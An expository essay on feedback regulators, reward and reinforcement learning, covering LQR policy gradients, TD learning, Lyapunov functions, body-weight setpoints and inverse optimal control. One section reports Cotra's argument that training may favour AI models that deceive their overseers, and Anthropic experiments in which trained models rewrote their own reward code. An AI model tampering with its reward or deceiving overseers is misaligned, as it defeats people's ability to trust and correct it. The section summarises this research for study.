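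They then added a roughly tuned proportional controller and let the network learn a correction to the controller's output, which improved training substantially. The proportional controller pushes the water the right way from the start.

### When the climb reaches the best regulator

The cost curve of the worked example has a single valley, so a learner that keeps descending will find the bottom. It isn't obvious that descending also works with more variables. In the general problem, the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), x and u are lists of numbers, the next state is a linear function of both, the cost is quadratic, and a matrix K replaces k. Engineers who know the system can calculate the best K by solving an equation. Fazel, Ge and colleagues (2018) proved in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* that policy gradient also finds the best K.

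The difficulty is that the problem is not convex. With three or more state variables, two controllers can each have a finite cost while the controller halfway between them has an infinite one. On such a landscape gradient descent might stop in a hollow far above the lowest point. Fazel and colleagues ruled this out by proving a property called gradient domination:

C(K) − C(K*) ≤ λ ‖∇C(K)‖²

K* is the best controller and λ is a constant that depends on the problem. If the slope on the right is zero, the excess cost on the left must be zero too, so any flat spot is a global optimum. In the worked example λ is 1.17, and at k = 0.3 the inequality bounds the excess cost by 25.8. The actual excess cost is 0.52, but the proof doesn't need a tight bound.

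Step size also matters, because too large a step can produce a controller that no longer stabilises the system, which makes the cost infinite. A step size of 0.4 would move k from 0.3 to 2.18, and the deviation would then change sign and grow by 18% at every time step. Fazel and colleagues showed that a small enough constant step size avoids this and shrinks the excess cost by at least a fixed proportion with each update. They also proved a version of this result for learners that don't know the system and estimate the slope from simulated runs with slightly altered controllers. The number of runs needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and the accuracy required.

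The proof has two conditions beyond the linear system and quadratic cost. The starting states must vary in every direction, because otherwise some deviations might never occur and the slope would carry no information about correcting them. The first controller must also have a finite cost, so the learner has to start with a working regulator. In the example, k = 0 does not meet this condition, because it leaves x at 1 for ever, which makes the cost infinite and leaves no slope to follow.

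Discounting removes the second condition. With γ = 0.5, doing nothing has a total cost of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, and the slope of the cost at k = 0 is −4. One gradient step of size 0.05 gives k = 0.2, which stabilises the system. *Stabilizing Dynamical Systems via Policy Gradient Methods* (2021) turns this into a general procedure that starts from the zero controller and raises the discount factor to 1 in stages. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2025) uses the same method to find one controller that stabilises many sampled systems at once.

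Other work has reduced the amount of experience needed. Under early bounds, it could grow with as much as the fifth power of the accuracy, so halving the permitted error would multiply the experience by 32. In the best later results, halving the error roughly doubles the experience. *(Cheap) Stochastic Policy Gradient Converges with High Probability for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Li and Xie, 2026) achieves this rate with a learner that updates after only a few interactions each time, and bounds the probability that the learner ever becomes unstable. Such updates are very noisy, and if one makes the controller unstable, the cost is no longer finite and the learner cannot descend it. Earlier guarantees for learners of this kind either held only with constant probability, or held on average and assumed that every controller along the way was stable. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for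 Entropy Regularized Linear-Quadratic Control* (2025) extends convergence to systems with multiplicative noise and to a regularised objective that favours some randomness in the policy.

The guarantee weakens when the controller can't observe the whole state. *Analysis of the Optimization Landscape of Linear Quadratic Gaussian (LQG) Control* (2021) cites a result that the stabilising controllers that react only to the latest measurement can form many separate regions, and a learner that moves in small steps can't cross the gaps between them. Gradient domination also fails in general. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Free Output Feedback Stabilization via Policy Gradient Methods*, therefore seek only to stabilise the system, not to find the best controller.

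Giving the controller memory helps. In *No Spurious Local Minima in Full-Order Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, Zheng and Tang (2026) prove that when the controller has as many internal variables as the system, every local minimum of the cost is a global one. Gradient descent may still stall at flat spots that are not optimal, but some small change to the controller then lowers the cost, though internal variables may have to be added first.

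All of these results are for linear systems with quadratic costs. They show that reward-driven learning can build the best regulator of this standard kind, but not that it can do the same for a walking robot or a foraging animal.

### Learners that follow no gradient

Much of reinforcement learning works by estimating values, as Q-learning does. Yoshida and colleagues note that most studies of homeostatic agents have used such methods, in particular temporal-difference (TD) learning, although policy gradients would work too. After a move from state s to state s′ with reward r, TD learning changes the parameters w of its value estimate V by

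Δw = α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)] ∇V(s)

where α is the step size. This looks like gradient descent on the squared error in the brackets. But the target r + γV(s′) also depends on w, and the update treats it as fixed. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes such methods as semi-gradient, since they use only part of the gradient.

The update isn't the gradient of any other function either. If it were, raising the estimate for state B would affect the update for state A exactly as much as raising A's estimate affects B's update, because the order of taking two derivatives doesn't matter. Suppose a system cycles through A, B, C and back to A, and the learner stores one estimate for each state. Raising B's estimate by 1 raises the bracket in A's update by γ, since B follows A, but raising A's estimate doesn't change B's update. *Stochastic Approximation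 with Markov Noise* (2020) outlines a proof for linear value estimates in general.

According to *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting* (2020), however, the average TD update is exactly a gradient if the process is reversible, meaning that in the long run it moves from A to B as often as from B to A. An animal's hydration is not reversible in this sense if it falls slowly and recovers in a few gulps. In the general linear case, if the learner's data come from the policy it is evaluating, the update still moves towards the solution, but not by the steepest route. *Target-Based Temporal Difference Learning* (2019) instead treats each update as a gradient step towards a target that then moves.

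The difference matters in practice because a learner that follows no fixed slope may diverge. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a small example. State 1 always leads to state 2, which leads back to itself, and every reward is zero, so both true values are zero. The learner estimates these values as θ and 2θ, where θ is its only parameter. With γ = 0.99 and a step size of α, an update from state 1 raises θ by 0.98αθ, while an update from state 2 lowers it by 0.04αθ. If the system is left to run, it spends nearly all its time in state 2, so θ shrinks to zero, the correct value. If 99% of the training data come from state 1 instead, θ grows without limit. With a step size of 0.1, it passes 10,000 times its starting value within 100 average updates.

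In 1995, Leemon Baird published a six-state example in which Q-learning fails in the same way. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) attributes this failure to the combination of approximate values, updates based on other estimates, and data from a different policy. Its claim that any two of these are safe together is too strong, since *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting* points out that TD learning with nonlinear estimates can also diverge. Baird's remedy was to descend the true gradient of the squared error, which guarantees convergence, but to a different answer.

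Learning can still succeed without the separate estimates for each state and action that Watkins's proof relies on. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network, combines all three of the survey's ingredients but is stable enough in practice. The method trains on stored past experience and calculates its targets from a separate copy of the network.

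Alonso, Fairbank and Mondragon (2015), in *Back to optimality*, propose an alternative with psychological models of regulation in mind. Their method learns the slope of the future cost with respect to the state, which requires a model of the environment. They prove that if these slopes are correct along a path, and every action on it is the best one given the slopes, then small changes to the actions don't alter the total cost to first order. This result applies to a finished solution, and it doesn't guarantee that the path is the best overall.

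Policy gradient algorithms may not follow a gradient. The correct formula for the gradient of a discounted return weights the term for step t by γᵗ, but many programs leave that weight out. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota, 2019) proves that the resulting update need not be the gradient of any function. It also gives an example in which the exact average update drives the policy towards the worst one possible, by both the discounted and the undiscounted return. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the usual update as a biased approximation to the undiscounted gradient, which helps explain why it often works. "Gradient ascent on reward" is therefore a loose description of many reinforcement learners, including some that produce excellent regulators.

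### After training stops

Once training has set k to 0.618, an engineer can freeze it and disconnect the reward. A deviation of 1 then shrinks to 0.38, 0.15, 0.06 and so on. If something pushes x up to 2, the controller brings it down in the same proportions. It only needs to measure x and multiply by −0.618. Reversing the sign of the reward at this stage would not change the behaviour, but doing so during training would ruin the controller.

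The water-tank controller of Zhang and colleagues also uses reward only during training. Its network takes the state and the setpoint as inputs and produces a pump voltage, so the operator can still change the target at run time. The simpler controller has its target of 0 built into the rule u = −kx, so a new reward centred on 1 would have no effect without more training.

A finished regulator thus responds to the deviation rather than to reward. A proportional controller may leave a steady-state offset under a constant disturbance, and if its parameters are fixed, it will keep doing so however low its reward falls. An agent that keeps learning does respond to reward, but by changing its parameters, usually over many trials.

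### Turner's argument about reward

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner made a broader version of this point in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), a LessWrong essay. He argued that reward strengthens whatever computations produced the rewarded action, and that the agent may never represent reward at all. He concluded that a capable agent trained by reinforcement learning won't necessarily try to get as much reward as possible, though many writers had assumed it would, perhaps by seizing control of the reward signal.

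Turner's example is an agent whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The training strengthens the computations active at those moments, which concern rubbish and bins. If the agent later works out that it could press the button itself, doing so would strengthen button-pressing, but the agent has no reason to seek that effect unless earlier training had already made it value the button. Turner limited the argument to policy-gradient methods that learn without a model of the environment. An agent that predicts the future rewards of different plans and picks the plan with the highest total does use reward as a target at run time.

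The regulator supports Turner's basic claim, because it is optimal for its reward but contains nothing that represents reward. It doesn't show what a large neural network would learn, because a controller with one adjustable number can only be a proportional controller, while a large network could learn to represent its own training process. Ajeya Cotra used this possibility to argue for nearly the opposite conclusion in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022). If a model understands how people score it, doing whatever earns the highest score, including deceiving them, will sometimes beat doing the task honestly, so training would favour models that aim at the score. The disagreement is partly about whether such behaviour occurs often enough during training for reward to strengthen it.

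Experiments give some support to both sides. Lauro Langosco and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end. Rewarding the agent for getting coins had trained it to go where the coin used to be, which fits Turner's account well.

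Carson Denison and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested for something closer to Cotra's worry in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained language models on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, starting with flattery, and then gave them access to the code that computed their reward. A model that had been through the whole series rewrote that code in 45 of 32,768 trials, although no earlier task had rewarded doing so. A model without this training never rewrote it in 100,000 trials. Training can therefore lead a model to pursue the reward signal. But this was rare, and it appeared after the researchers had repeatedly rewarded similar behaviour, as one would expect from Turner's account of how reward works.

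## When the system's own motion climbs a reward

Once training has ended, a regulator's parameters stay put, but the regulated variable goes on moving, and that motion could itself be a climb. Mathematicians call it a gradient flow if at every point it follows the steepest slope of some function of the state. For a regulator the obvious function is the drive, and the claim is then that

x′ = −∇D(x)

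where x is the deviation, x′ is its rate of change and ∇D is the slope of D, pointing in the direction in which D rises fastest. With the level reward, −D, going straight down the drive means going straight up the reward.

This is nearly always true with a single variable. If the heating unit works continuously, so that e′ = −ke, the right-hand side is the slope of −½ke², and the temperature climbs that curve to its peak at the setpoint. Any smooth rule for one variable has such a curve, found by integrating the rule. With only two directions to move in, a regulator that moves towards its setpoint automatically takes the steepest route. The claim is therefore informative only when there are two or more variables.

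### A regulator that circles its target

Take two variables with setpoints at zero, and suppose that each one's deviation also pushes the other:

x′ = −x + 3y
y′ = −3x − y

The squared distance from the setpoint changes at the rate 2xx′ + 2yy′. The terms in xy cancel, leaving −2(x² + y²). The distance therefore falls by 63% in each unit of time from every starting point, which makes the system a good regulator by any ordinary standard.

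At the point (1, 0), the velocity is (−1, −3). The distance to the origin would fall fastest in the direction (−1, 0), straight towards the origin. The angle between these two directions is about 72 degrees, and it is the same everywhere else. The state moves three times as fast sideways as it does inwards, so it spirals. It makes a full turn in 2.1 units of time, while the distance falls to 12% of its starting value. During that turn, x overshoots its setpoint and reaches −0.37 before turning back.

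The distance still falls because 72 degrees is less than 90, and any direction within 90 degrees of steepest descent goes downhill. The same is true of learning. In *Learning to control non-equilibrium dynamics using local imperfect gradients*, Floyd, Dinner and Vaikuntanathan (2024) trained a simulated chain of random transitions with deliberately distorted error signals. Learning still reached the target, though by a different path, as long as the distortion met a mathematical condition that kept the updates pointing broadly downhill.

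Choosing a reward other than distance would not make this spiral a steepest climb, at least if one measures steps in the ordinary way. In a gradient flow, the effect of y on x′ must equal the effect of x on y′, which is the same test that temporal-difference learning failed. Here the two effects are +3 and −3. *Adaptive Susceptibility and Heterogeneity in Contagion Models on Networks* (2019) states a consequence of this condition: close to an equilibrium, a gradient system has only real eigenvalues. Eigenvalues are numbers that describe how fast a system shrinks, grows or turns, and an imaginary part means turning. This regulator's eigenvalues are −1 ± 3i, so its motion is not the ordinary gradient flow of any reward function over its states.

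### What falls along every path

The distance in this example is a Lyapunov function, meaning a function of the state that falls along every path and is lowest at the equilibrium. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced such functions in the 1890s to prove that a system is stable without solving its equations of motion.

*Metriplectic relaxation to equilibria* (2025) sets out a weak and a strong form of his theorem. The weak form requires only that the function never rises, and it guarantees that a state that starts close enough to the equilibrium stays close. If the function is also "strict", falling everywhere except at the equilibrium, the strong form guarantees that nearby states converge to the equilibrium as well, which is called asymptotic stability. Without the terms −x and −y, the example meets only the weak condition, and the state circles the setpoint for ever at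 a constant distance. Neither form restricts the route the state takes.

Converse theorems show that every asymptotically stable equilibrium has a strict Lyapunov function, as *Strict Lyapunov functions and energy decay in Hamiltonian chains with degenerate damping* (2024) recalls. Any regulator that reliably returns its variables to a setpoint therefore has some function that behaves like a drive, though it may not resemble the distance from that setpoint. *Lyapunov functions obtained from first order approximations* (2015) shows that the function can itself be a distance, if the measure of length is allowed to vary from place to place. This holds for suitably regular systems that return from everywhere, and do so exponentially fast near the equilibrium. So with enough freedom in defining distance, almost any stable system can be described as always getting closer to its setpoint.

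### A ruler made to fit

Bárta, Chill and Fašangová (2012), in *Every ordinary differential equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system*, proved that if a system has a strict Lyapunov function, there is a measure of distance under which the system follows the steepest descent of that function wherever it is moving. This measure is a Riemannian metric, a rule that gives every small step a length, which may depend on the step's starting point and direction.

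The steepest direction depends on how distance is measured, because "steepest" means the largest drop for a step of a given length. Surace, Pfister and colleagues (2018), in *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function*, give the example of a mountaineer who plans a route at right angles to the contour lines on a map. If the map is sheared, the same rule produces a different route up the same mountain.

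For the spiralling regulator at (1, 0), compare a tiny step in the direction (−1, 0) with one in the direction (−1, −3). Both reduce the distance from the setpoint at the same initial rate, because both have the same inward part. With an ordinary ruler their lengths are in the ratio 1 to 3.16, so the direct step is steeper. A follow-up by Bárta, *Every evolution equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system*, contains a formula for the new measure. Applied here, it gives a step (a, b) the length

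√(a² + (b − 3a)²)

Now the direct step has length 3.16 and the system's own step has length 1, so the spiral is the steepest way down. But the 3 in this formula comes from the regulator's equations. The recipe splits every step into a part along the contour line and a part along the system's motion, and defines the two parts as perpendicular, which is why the motion crosses the contours at right angles.

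There are also many such rulers. Bárta shows that changing the starting metric or the Lyapunov function generally changes the result. *On Lyapunov functions and gradient flow structures in linear consensus systems* (2014) likewise finds that the problem generally has several solutions for networks whose members move towards agreement.

The metric can also fail at the setpoint, since the theorem covers only states in which the system is moving. In the example, a unit step in the x direction has length 3.16 at points just to the right of the setpoint and length 1 at points just above it, however close those points are, so no single length fits at the setpoint. Bárta proves that for spiralling systems of this kind no twice-differentiable Lyapunov function and no choice of metric avoids the problem, and notes that spirals are common in systems with inertia and damping. A pendulum swinging to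 rest in air is one example. When a system doesn't spiral, choosing a better function may be enough. Surace and colleagues try to describe the one-variable rule x′ = −x as descent of x⁴, but the measure of length this requires shrinks to zero at the setpoint, which a metric may not do. Using x² instead avoids this problem.

So the theorem gives very little support to the claim that regulators climb a reward. It doesn't identify a reward or a metric in advance, and it applies to every system that settles, including a marble in a bowl of treacle. Surace and colleagues raise the same objection to the many theories in neuroscience in which the brain descends some cost function. With n variables, a metric has n(n + 1)/2 free functions, which is 3 for two variables and 55 for ten. Unless something else fixes these functions, the theory loses predictive power, because a great many motions count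 as gradient descent in some metric.

They suggest choosing the metric first, for example by treating changes as equal in size if they use the same amount of metabolic energy, and then checking whether the system descends. This would make the claim testable. A metric has to be chosen anyway when the variables have different units, as temperature and body water do. The 72-degree angle also depends on units, and would be 45 degrees if y were measured in units three times as large. The circling remains whatever units are used, so it is much better evidence against a gradient flow than the angle is.

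### Setpoints and settling points

Being able to find a function after the fact also matters in a long dispute about body weight. Many adults' weight is fairly stable for years, and one explanation is that the body defends a setpoint. *Sex matters*, a review of fat tissue and metabolism, describes the usual version, in which fat releases a signal, possibly the hormone leptin, and the brain compares it with a predetermined level and adjusts hunger and energy use. The alternative is a settling point, where opposing influences produce a stable weight without a stored target value.

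A simple mechanism can produce a settling point. Suppose a person eats 2,400 kilocalories a day and burns 32 per kilogram of body weight. At 75 kg, they burn as much as they eat. Above that weight they burn more than they eat and lose weight, and below it they gain. Their weight returns to 75 kg after any disturbance, though nothing in the body represents that value.

Keramati and Gutkin, whose theory needs a setpoint, reply that one can rewrite any such system with an energy function that is lowest at the settling point, and that this function is equivalent to their drive. They told the reviewers that the choice between the two descriptions is "only a matter of the point of view".

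Mathematically, any system that settles can be described as climbing a reward. With one variable, integrating the rule gives the energy function directly. With several, the converse theorems supply a Lyapunov function, but it may not have the shape of Keramati and Gutkin's drive, and the system may not follow its slope unless distance is measured in a way chosen to fit the motion. The description fails for systems that never settle. If a hormone level keeps cycling, no function of the state can fall all the way round the cycle, because it must return to its starting value when the state does.

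Even where the rewriting works, it doesn't show that anything stores the target. If portions grow and the person eats 2,720 kilocalories, their weight settles at 85 kg instead, and the lowest point of the energy function moves there too. The function summarises where the weight will end up, given what the person eats.

Now give the person a real setpoint of 75 kg, with a brain that cuts intake by 128 kilocalories for every kilogram above it. The same larger portions raise the weight only until

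2,720 − 128(W − 75) = 32W

which gives W = 77. There is a steady-state offset of 2 kg instead of a gain of 10. This system has an energy function as well, a steeper bowl with its lowest point at 77. Watching the weight return after a short illness would show only how steep the bowl is. To tell the two people apart, one has to look at what they eat. The first goes on eating 2,720 kilocalories, while the second drifts down to 2,464. Setpoint or settling point is thus a matter of viewpoint if one only wants to describe the return to a stable weight, but not if one wants to predict what larger portions will do.

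Whether the human body defends a setpoint for weight is an open question. Keijer, Hoevenaars and colleagues (2014), in *Nutrigenomics of Body Weight Regulation*, argue that a defended setpoint fits badly with the worldwide rise in obesity and that no one has found one. They prefer the settling-point model. *Recent advances in understanding body weight homeostasis in humans* reports no consensus and describes a third model, the "dual intervention point" model, which combines the two. In it, weight drifts between an upper and a lower limit, and biological control acts only beyond them. According to the review, this control is unlikely to be apparent in affluent societies, where environment and culture can override it.

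The rise in obesity is weaker evidence than it looks, because a setpoint may move. According to *Fatness and fitness*, an evolutionary analysis, models of fat storage predict a critical level of reserves below which an animal tries to gain more, and this level may rise or fall as food becomes more plentiful. If it rises, a population with more food would get heavier even though every member was defending a target.

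Temperature makes a better case for a stored target. In their reply to the reviewers, Keramati and Gutkin describe a proposed circuit in the hypothalamus, the brain region that controls body temperature. Some neurons there fire faster as the body warms, while others are unaffected by temperature. The two groups have opposite effects on the cells that trigger heat loss and heat production, and these effects balance at 37 °C. This is also a balance of opposing influences, so a setpoint needn't be an explicit number, but the temperature-insensitive cells do provide a reference. If their firing changed, the body would defend a different temperature, even in the same weather and with the same insulation. We could not tell from an energy function fitted to the whole body whether such cells exist.

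### When the best path first leads away

In the cases so far, the drive has at least fallen along the way, but Yoshida and colleagues describe one in which a good regulator should let it rise. When two internal variables affect each other, returning one to its target may require moving the other away from its own. In their example, an infection raises the body's immune signals. Body temperature then rises too, which temporarily increases the total deviation but helps bring the immune signals back to normal.

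Here is an example of the trade-off with invented numbers. Suppose the immune signal is 4 units above its setpoint, the temperature is normal, and the drive is the straight-line distance from the setpoint. Without a fever, the signal falls by 0.5 a day. A fever of 3 units takes a day to develop. The signal stays at 4 during that day, then falls by 2 a day.

| | Drive at the end of each day | Sum |
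|---|---|---|
| No fever | 3.5, 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5, 0 | 14 |
| Fever | 5, 3.6, 0 | 8.6 |

An agent that always moved down the slope of its drive would never start the fever, whereas one that minimised the total would start it at once unless it discounted heavily. At γ = 0.5, the discounted sums are 6.8 with the fever and 6.0 without, so the second agent would accept the longer illness.

The agent with the fever climbs the value of its state, not its immediate reward. The total drive still to come is 8.6 at the start, 3.6 after one day and zero after two. Without discounting, this total falls at every step along the best path as long as there is still some drive to remove, so it serves as a Lyapunov function. The value of the state is minus this total, so a regulator can steadily increase value while its level reward gets worse.

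Temporarily moving away from the target is worthwhile only if it changes what can happen afterwards. Keramati and Gutkin predict that an animal offered two outcomes, one that reduces its deviation and one that increases it by the same amount, will take the helpful one first, because discounting makes later deviations count for less. In the fever case, the warming has to come first, because the immune signal falls quickly only once the body is warm.

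Physiologists usually treat fever as a rise in the temperature setpoint, because a person with a rising fever feels cold and shivers at 38 °C. Described this way, fever corrects a deviation instead of creating one. Yoshida and colleagues point out that a learner with fixed setpoints can behave as though its setpoints moved, so it may not be possible to tell from behaviour alone which description is right.

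### Climbing without a known target

Some systems drive a measured quantity upward as they run, without a target value for it. Engineers call this extremum-seeking control. It is commonly used with solar panels, whose power output peaks at a voltage that shifts with sunlight and temperature. The controller varies the voltage slightly and measures the power. It raises the voltage if power increases with voltage, and lowers it if power decreases.

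Suppose the output is 10 − (u − 4)², where u is the setting, and the controller is at u = 2. Trying 2.1 gives 6.39 and trying 1.9 gives 5.59, so the estimated slope is 0.8/0.2 = 4 and the controller increases u. At u = 4, the two trials give the same output and the climb stops. The controller does not store the best setting, 4, or the maximum output, 10. If a cloud moves the peak to u = 3, the same procedure finds it.

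Unlike the trained regulator with k = 0.618, the solar controller uses its score as it runs. Reversing the sign of the power reading would make it drive the output down. It also has to keep making small changes to its setting, because a single power reading doesn't show which direction increases the power.

Bacteria climb in a similar way. *Escherichia coli* swims in fairly straight runs of about a second, broken by tumbles that point it in a new random direction. It is too small to learn much by comparing the concentration of food at its two ends, so it compares the present concentration with that of a few seconds ago. When the concentration is rising, it tumbles less often. Runs towards food therefore last longer than runs away from it, and the cell drifts towards higher concentrations (chemotaxis), though any one run may go the wrong way.

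The bacterium also contains a regulator. If the background concentration jumps and then stays constant, the tumbling rate changes briefly and returns to its old level, which keeps the cell sensitive to further changes. One enzyme adds chemical tags to the cell's receptors at a nearly constant rate, and another removes them at a rate that grows with the receptors' activity. The activity can be steady only where the two rates match, and that level doesn't depend on the food concentration. This is a form of what engineers call integral action. The level looks like a settling point because two opposing enzymes fix it, but the cell restores it after changes in its surroundings, as a setpoint regulator would. The bacterium holds its signalling activity constant in order to climb the food gradient, so a good account of it needs to describe both the regulation and the climbing.

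Karin and Alon (2022), in *The dopamine circuit as a reward-taxis navigation system*, propose that the brain does something similar using dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning, motivation and movement. They used recordings of neurons from behavioural experiments to build a model of how dopamine responds and how it affects movement, and found that it shares core features with chemotaxis. In their "reward-taxis", expected reward takes the place of the attractant. However, the analogy comes from a model, and a shared mathematical form doesn't show that animals find their way mainly by this method. Expected reward also differs from sugar in the water because the animal usually has to learn it before there is a slope to climb.

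*Endotaxis* describes one way a brain could build such a slope. In this model, a simple neural circuit learns the layout of a place and generates a "virtual odour", which the animal follows to a chosen location using its ability to track a smell to its source. The animal has a target and reaches it by climbing a signal that its brain has made from that target.

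## Reading a reward back from a working regulator

A regulator may do exactly what the best policy for some reward would do, even if it never learned from reward and its motion does not follow the slope of any function. Finding such a reward requires working backwards from the behaviour. Control engineers call this inverse optimal control, and machine-learning researchers call their version inverse reinforcement learning.

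### A reward that fits everything

Some reward always fits. Take the heating unit that corrects 2.5 times the deviation every minute, so that the room swings further and further from 20 °C. If x is the deviation and u the correction, its rule is u = −2.5x. Now charge the unit a cost, which is a negative reward, of

(u + 2.5x)²

at every step. The unit's own rule keeps this cost at zero and no other rule can go lower, so the unit is an optimal agent. The same trick works for any rule, and a reward of zero for everything works for all of them at once.

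A reward like this predicts nothing new, because whoever writes it must already know what the regulator does in every state. It can also describe a bad regulator just as well as a good one. *Constrained Controller and Observer Design by Inverse Optimality* (Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) uses such a cost in one of its proofs. In one of the paper's examples, this cost is zero for a controller that makes the deviation grow by 10% at every step.

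The claim that a regulator maximises a reward is therefore informative only if some rewards are excluded. Engineers usually ask for a "meaningful" cost. For linear systems, *A Complete Inverse Optimality Study for a Tank-Liquid System* (2024) defines this as a quadratic penalty on the state plus another on the control action, each growing without limit in every direction. Such a cost describes an agent that tries to stay near its target without using too much effort, which not every regulator does.

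### Kalman's question

In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (1964), the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked which linear feedback laws are the best ones for some cost of this kind. The earlier system x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), with u = −kx, gives a simple case. Let each step cost x² + ρu², where ρ (rho) is the price of effort. Starting from x = 1, the total cost is (1 + ρk²)/(2k − k²), and setting its slope to zero gives

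ρ = (1 − k)/k²

A gain of k = 0.5 is therefore optimal if ρ = 2. The trained gain of 0.618 is optimal if ρ = 1, the value used in its training, and k = 1 is optimal if effort is not penalised.

A gain of k = 1.5 also stabilises the system, since the deviation runs 1, −0.5, 0.25 and so on. But for this gain to maximise reward, ρ would have to be −0.22, which is a bonus for effort. No penalty on effort would work, because k = 0.5 produces deviations of exactly the same size with a third of the effort. Even with the bonus, k = 1.5 is best only if one forbids rules that never settle. With k = 3, the deviation would run 1, −2, 4, and the agent would collect a net bonus that grows with every step.

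Kalman worked in continuous time and gave a test for any stable linear law with a single control input. If the loop is cut just after the controller and a steady oscillation is sent into the controlled system, the signal passes through the system and the controller and comes back changed. The return difference is the signal sent in minus the signal that comes back, divided by the signal sent in. Kalman proved that the law is optimal if and only if the magnitude of the return difference is at least one at every frequency. When the loop is closed, feedback divides an outside disturbance by the return difference, so an optimal law never amplifies a disturbance at any frequency.

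In the system x′ = x + u, the deviation x grows if nothing opposes it. The law u = −kx stabilises it whenever k is above 1, but meets Kalman's condition only when k is at least 2. With k = 1.5, a constant push of 1 moves x to 2 and the controller responds with −3, so the net push is −2, twice the size of the original. With k = 3, the same push moves x to 0.5 and the controller responds with −1.5, so the net push is −0.5, half the size of the original.

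In this example, every optimal gain is at least 2 and any gain above 1 is stable, so an optimal controller keeps the system stable even if its motor loses almost half its strength. Every control law that meets Kalman's condition tolerates the same loss, and also keeps the system stable however much stronger the motor becomes.

The guarantee assumes that the controller measures the whole state and reacts without delay. Regulators that act in separate steps have a smaller stability margin. In the x + u system, an optimal gain can grow by any factor below two without causing instability, whereas increasing k = 1.5 by a third makes the system unstable.

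For nonlinear systems with more than a few variables, the forward problem of finding the best law for a given cost is practically unsolvable. According to the tank-liquid study, engineers therefore construct a law that works and then look for a meaningful cost that it minimises. *Inverse Optimal Feedback and Gain Margins for Unicycle Stabilization* (2025) does this for a unicycle that has to reach a fixed position and heading. The controller has two gains, and any positive values make it optimal for some cost. The cost of forward speed becomes infinite once the unicycle has arrived, which penalises leaving again. The gains also appear in the cost's penalty on the state, so each controller gets a cost made to fit it. This cost is much better than the trivial reward, because it is zero only at the target and at rest, but it falls well short of identifying the controller's actual goal.

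How much the claim of optimality excludes depends on the permitted costs, even in linear systems. Zanon and Bemporad prove that every stabilising linear law is optimal for some positive quadratic cost if the cost may include a term that mixes state and action. For k = 1.5, their construction can give

½x² + (u + 2x)²

The second part charges the agent for doing anything other than u = −2x, so it is the trivial reward for a nearby rule. The ½x² then pulls the best gain down from 2 to 1.5. For the x + u system, the possibilities are:

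| Permitted cost per step | Gains that are optimal for some such cost |
|---|---|
| Any function of x and u | All of them, including 2.5 |
| Positive quadratic, with a mixed term in xu | All stabilising gains, between 0 and 2 |
| x² + ρu², with ρ zero or positive | Above 0 and up to 1 |

In the middle row, calling a regulator optimal adds nothing to calling it stable. Only the last row excludes regulators that work.

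### One behaviour, several rewards

Even a strict limit on the form of the reward may leave many candidates. Zanon and Bemporad show that infinitely many quadratic costs produce the same stabilising gain. Some differences between them are harmless, such as doubling every reward or adding a shaping term.

Other differences matter a great deal. In the x + u system, an undiscounted agent with ρ = 2 will choose k = 0.5, and so will an agent with a discount factor of 0.5 and ρ = 2/3. The second agent gives less weight to both the distant future and effort, but no record of behaviour in this system could distinguish it from the first.

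If the motor weakens so that each correction has half its former effect, the best gain for the patient agent rises to 0.59, because otherwise the deviation would last too long. The best gain for the impatient agent falls to 0.47, because a correction now achieves less for the same effort. The trivial reward −(u + 0.5x)² still gives 0.5, since it rewards only following the old rule. A change in circumstances can therefore reveal differences between rewards that had been indistinguishable, provided the regulator can adapt. A regulator with a fixed gain will keep using 0.5, whichever reward produced that gain.

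Small errors in measuring the gain can also lead to very different inferred rewards. A gain of 0.05 implies a ρ of 380, while a gain of 0.06 implies 261. *Inverse stochastic optimal controls* (2020) treats this as part of the inverse problem and looks for conditions under which a small change in the data produces only a small change in the inferred cost. It covers noisy systems with a fixed end time, and describes its conditions as a first attempt.

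### Perceptual control theory

William Powers, a medical physicist, began developing perceptual control theory in the 1950s and set it out in his 1973 book *Behavior: The Control of Perception*. The theory's main claim is that organisms act to keep what they perceive at values they have set internally. It does not use reward to explain individual actions.

Powers's *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (1978) blames psychologists' misuse of control theory partly on engineers' diagrams. Engineers draw the setpoint as an input because a user will adjust it, and psychologists mistook this input for a stimulus. Powers argues that an animal's setpoint is set by processes inside the animal, and that outsiders can only infer it from the state the animal keeps restoring.

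He also insists that a control system controls its input, not its output. Suppose a sensed variable is the sum of an action and an outside disturbance, its setpoint is zero, and the action is −100 times whatever the system senses. A disturbance of 10 then produces an action of −9.9 and leaves the sensed variable at 0.099. The action is nearly equal and opposite to the disturbance, which the system may be unable to sense directly, while the sensed variable hardly moves. Sensor noise of a few tenths of a unit would hide most of the relation between that variable and the action. This is why perceptual control theory, as The Psychologist explains, predicts no reliable statistical relation between input and output when control is good, and a researcher looking for the stimulus that causes each response may find very little.

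Most actions involve several controllers. Johnson, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation of a Perceptual Controller for an Inverted Pendulum Robot*, give the example of sipping cold water. One controller compares the temperature at the lips with the desired temperature, and its output becomes the setpoint of a lower controller for wrist angle. Only the lowest level acts on the muscles.

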